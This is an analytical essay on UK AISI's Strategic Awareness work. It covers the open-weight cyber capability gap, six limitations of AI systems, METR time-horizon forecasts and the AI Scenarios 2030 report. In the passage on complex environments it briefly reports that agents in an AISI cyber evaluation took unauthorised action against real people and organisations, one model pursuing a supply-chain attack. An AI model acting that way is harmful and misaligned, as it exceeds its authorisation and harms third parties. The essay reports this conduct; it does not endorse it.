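The other update was about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Both the cyber researchers and the Strategic Awareness team work on this. The cyber team's advert lists the capabilities of open-weight models as an example of the questions its staff answer. In March 2026, the institute advertised for a Strategic Awareness Product Lead with deep expertise in a subject, and gave the "open weight capability gap" as its example.

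AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the source of the estimate that leading open models lag the frontier by four to seven months. Researchers test an open model, find the leading closed model with a similar score, and count the months between their release dates. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so the range slightly understates its lag.

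In similar tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months, so by the July result the gap on the institute's own cyber tests had narrowed by two or three months. The December report gives a smaller figure for the same year, four to eight months, but that came from other organisations' tests of more general abilities, and comparing it with the July result would hide most of this narrowing.

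The models also differ in price. At advertised rates, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with little money might accept the weaker DeepSeek model because it allows about seventy attempts for the price of one with Claude.

The evaluators themselves concluded that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's best cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards. This goes beyond measuring what models can do and is the sort of advice one might expect from Strategic Awareness. However, AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

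That caution soon proved useful. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that month, found that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. This is consistent with the narrower gap, because the July comparison matched open models with closed ones from February or earlier, and frontier models had improved a lot in April. An open model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable if the big jump happened in those months. An official who had heard only that the gap was shrinking could easily have expected Kimi K3 to be more dangerous than it was.

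## The team's published report and how its indicators have moved

A single trend can mislead officials, as the shrinking open-weight gap did before Kimi K3, so it helps to follow several kinds of evidence. Heitmann and colleagues tried to assemble a set of these in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the Strategic Awareness team's one published report. They asked what still separated the AI systems of September 2025 from AGI, and what evidence would show that the remaining barriers were being overcome. AISI's blog post *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises their answers.

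The post came out on 23 October 2025, and in April 2026 it was still the only item in AISI's Strategic Awareness category. By late November 2026 the institute had added dozens of posts to its blog, none of them labelled Strategic Awareness. AISI's list leaves some posts unlabelled, including the team's own post, so a second piece could be among them, but most of the unlabelled titles concern cyber tests and evaluation methods.

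### The choice of experts

The team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with the institute's Research Unit. It used this work to draw up eight indicators, and for each gave a first assessment of the evidence and suggested what else to look at. The blog post groups the material under six headings.

Experts disagree about whether companies can reach AGI by scaling up large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, or will need a fundamentally different approach. The team mostly interviewed people who think scaling will be enough. AISI explained that the team did this because it wanted to analyse barriers to AGI in the relatively near future, and warned readers not to treat the result as the full range of expert opinion.

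The choice of interviewees is defensible. If AGI arrives within a few years, it will probably come from something close to present methods, because a new approach would take time to discover and develop. People waiting for a breakthrough also can't say much about what to measure on the way to it. But a sceptic might have named a barrier missing from the list, in which case every indicator could improve while AGI remained a long way off. A minister also can't use the interviews to judge how likely AGI is by a given date, since the team mostly left out people who would have argued for a low probability. The interviewees' criticisms are more credible, though, because they come from people who expect current systems to lead to AGI. Most of them agreed that those systems fail to produce original insights of scientific value.

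Another interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), found less agreement. Its participants were divided over whether a clear path to automated AI research already exists, and one thought automation would take a "quantum leap". The institute knew about such disagreements because it had paid the research group Epoch AI in 2024 to study researchers' differing predictions on the subject.

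### The six limitations in late 2026

The first limitation is weak performance on tasks that are hard to verify. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to a good result. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but much less well for strategic decisions, whose consequences may take years to appear and are hard to trace to any one choice. The institute suggested treating officially judged wins in competitions that no program can mark, such as certain essay prizes, as evidence of progress.

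Epoch AI has since tried a more demanding test, giving models the work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, however, and GPT-6.2 Astra only 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

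METR, the non-profit behind the time horizon measurements, asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff did not consider any of the results useful, but the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are therefore improving at hard-to-verify work from a low level, though it is uncertain whether they are improving as fast as they are at other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents a clear speed-up on several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

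Long tasks are the second limitation. In October 2025 the institute wrote that people still did better than models on tasks longer than a few hours, and the team proposed following METR's measurements and checking whether the trend held outside software. It also suggested reading models' written reasoning for signs of "executive functioning", such as deliberate efforts to stay on task. This indicator works only while models write down the reasoning they actually use. METR's measurements show much faster progress than the institute projected in its post.

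The third is performance in complex environments, where workers have to deal with other people, unexpected obstacles and competing priorities. The institute's examples were Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine and it failed to make a profit, and AI Village, in which teams of AI agents attempt projects such as raising money for charity. Some of the more striking evidence since then has come from things going wrong. In 2026 AISI disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A later post examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software or suppliers it relies on). These agents could evidently keep working outside a tightly controlled setting, though that is still some way from running a small business well.

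Reliability, the fourth limitation, is difficult partly because errors compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole task, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 90%. The team suggested tracking benchmarks of long reasoning problems, including RE-Bench and HCAST, and benchmarks of hallucination, in which a model confidently gives false information. But METR also draws most of its time horizon tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Better scores on those tasks would therefore appear under both long tasks and reliability, and officials should not count them as two independent signs of progress.

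Hallucination rates differ widely between leading models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from the previous month, the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates cover only the questions a model cannot answer correctly, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean fewer false answers overall. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 90 correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six false answers, roughly as many as a model that answers 50 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. The low rates still show that a company can build a strong model that usually declines to guess when it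 cannot answer correctly, but the high rates show that greater capability does not bring this about automatically.

Adaptability, the fifth, is the ability to learn on the job. Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without "continual learning", in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. The team's proposed evidence included LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two benchmarks of how well models handle context, and techniques that let a model adjust its own trained parameters, especially once these move from laboratory demonstrations into products. The best-known measurements of 2026 are little help in judging adaptability. METR's time horizon tasks are self-contained, so a model has little to learn about a particular workplace. Epoch's tasks require models to gather context, but a low mark for a research plan doesn't show whether the model lacked context or judgement.

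Original insight has changed the most. In 2025 the institute observed that AI agents built to write scientific papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. It proposed watching for AI-written papers in top journals and for a higher share of AI-generated hypotheses that hold up when tested. Results in mathematics have since gone well beyond those signs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions two open problems in theoretical physics that Claude Fable 5.2 solved.

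It isn't always clear whose insight it was. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve more credit for carrying out the idea than for having it. But the dispute is over one problem, so it hardly accounts for the other results.

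A more serious limit on the mathematical evidence is that proofs can be checked. In Epoch's research tasks, where no such check exists, Hong found that models still reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. The institute had made a similar complaint a year earlier. Models now seem capable of original insight mainly where their answers can be checked, so the first limitation on the list helps explain the last. Progress is uneven even among checkable subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

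Original insight matters especially because, as the institute's post notes, some experts see AI that assists or automates AI research as one of the most likely routes to AGI. METR investigated how far this had gone at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

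### The time horizon forecast

METR had found that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. In its post's only dated projection, the institute noted that if this continued, models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2030.

The horizon has grown faster than that. It was about an hour in March 2025, and at the old rate it would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

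A working month is about 167 hours, if a full-time worker does 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings needed to get there from 27 hours is

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6.

At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9 months, until around September 2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it takes about 18 months, until the middle of 2028. So even if progress slowed to its earlier pace, models would reach the milestone well before 2030. If the true starting horizon were half as long, the dates would slip by only one doubling, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate and seven at the slower one.

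This is an extrapolation, and the 27-hour figure comes from different tasks from the original trend. Mixing the two sets can distort the doubling time. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026. Comparing that with 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice as long as the one METR reports. METR needed new tasks because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An earlier expansion, from 170 tasks to 228, had also changed its estimates, which METR (2026) attributed mainly to the change of tasks and random noise. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times for the newest set are estimates.

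Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because some of the early growth was easy to achieve, the long-run trend is a worse guide to the future than it looks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with the logarithm of task length, but those tasks provide very little evidence about projects that last a month.

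Even a correct forecast would be easy to misread. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a month-long horizon might likewise complete some month-long projects every time and others never.

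Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Faisal reports that Naam's time horizons at 80% success were an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, and that the estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Starting from 16 minutes, reaching a working month would take more than nine doublings, or almost three years even at 3.6 months each. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The 80% standard is stricter than the one in the institute's projection, so the two dates are not directly comparable. But the gap is large enough that a brief on "month-long tasks" should specify the kind of task.

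### AI Scenarios 2030

The team's report is about technical barriers. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science produced with the institute's help, covers the consequences for the country.

The office developed its first scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It identified five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Removing the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the 2026 version the office rewrote the evidence and separated job losses from adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. That made six factors. It then grouped the five updated scenarios by how far AI's capabilities had advanced by 2030:

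| Capabilities by 2030 | Scenario | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has slowed, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, little economic gain, most harms contained |
| As above | Open Frontier | Wider adoption, modest growth, considerable job losses, widespread malicious use |
| Progress has continued, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear, the economy booms |
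| As above | Transformation Economy | AI does most tasks without people, job losses are widespread, profits go mostly overseas |
| Progress has taken off, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Strong growth and widespread job losses, with safety neglected in an arms race |

Three of the five scenarios thus involve something close to AGI as the team's report uses the term. The difference between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy illustrates the point in the institute's blog post that AI could become technically able to automate most cognitive labour long before employers do so. In Augmented Growth, legal and social considerations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks.

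The scenarios leave out any UK government response, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. *AI Scenarios 2030* also recommends "backcasting", as Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes. Officials choose a future they want, work backwards from 2030 to the steps that would lead there, and identify which of those steps the country can control. A department planning to retrain office workers might start from Augmented Growth and ask what training people would need by 2028 to move into the new jobs. It could then test the same plan against Transformation Economy, where there may be too few new jobs for retraining to solve the problem.

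A year of evidence has already made some outcomes for AI capabilities less likely, so the Government Office for Science seems to go too far in arguing that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. The office itself advises departments to monitor which future is approaching. The harder problem is choosing what to monitor. The office acknowledges that progress is "jagged", but it gives each uncertainty, including capability, a single rating from 1 to 5, which cannot show that unevenness. An official who followed only mathematics in late 2026 might conclude that the world was heading for Take-Off, while one who followed only Epoch's workplace tasks might expect something much slower. Departments would do better to track checkable and hard-to-check work separately, as the team's indicators allow.
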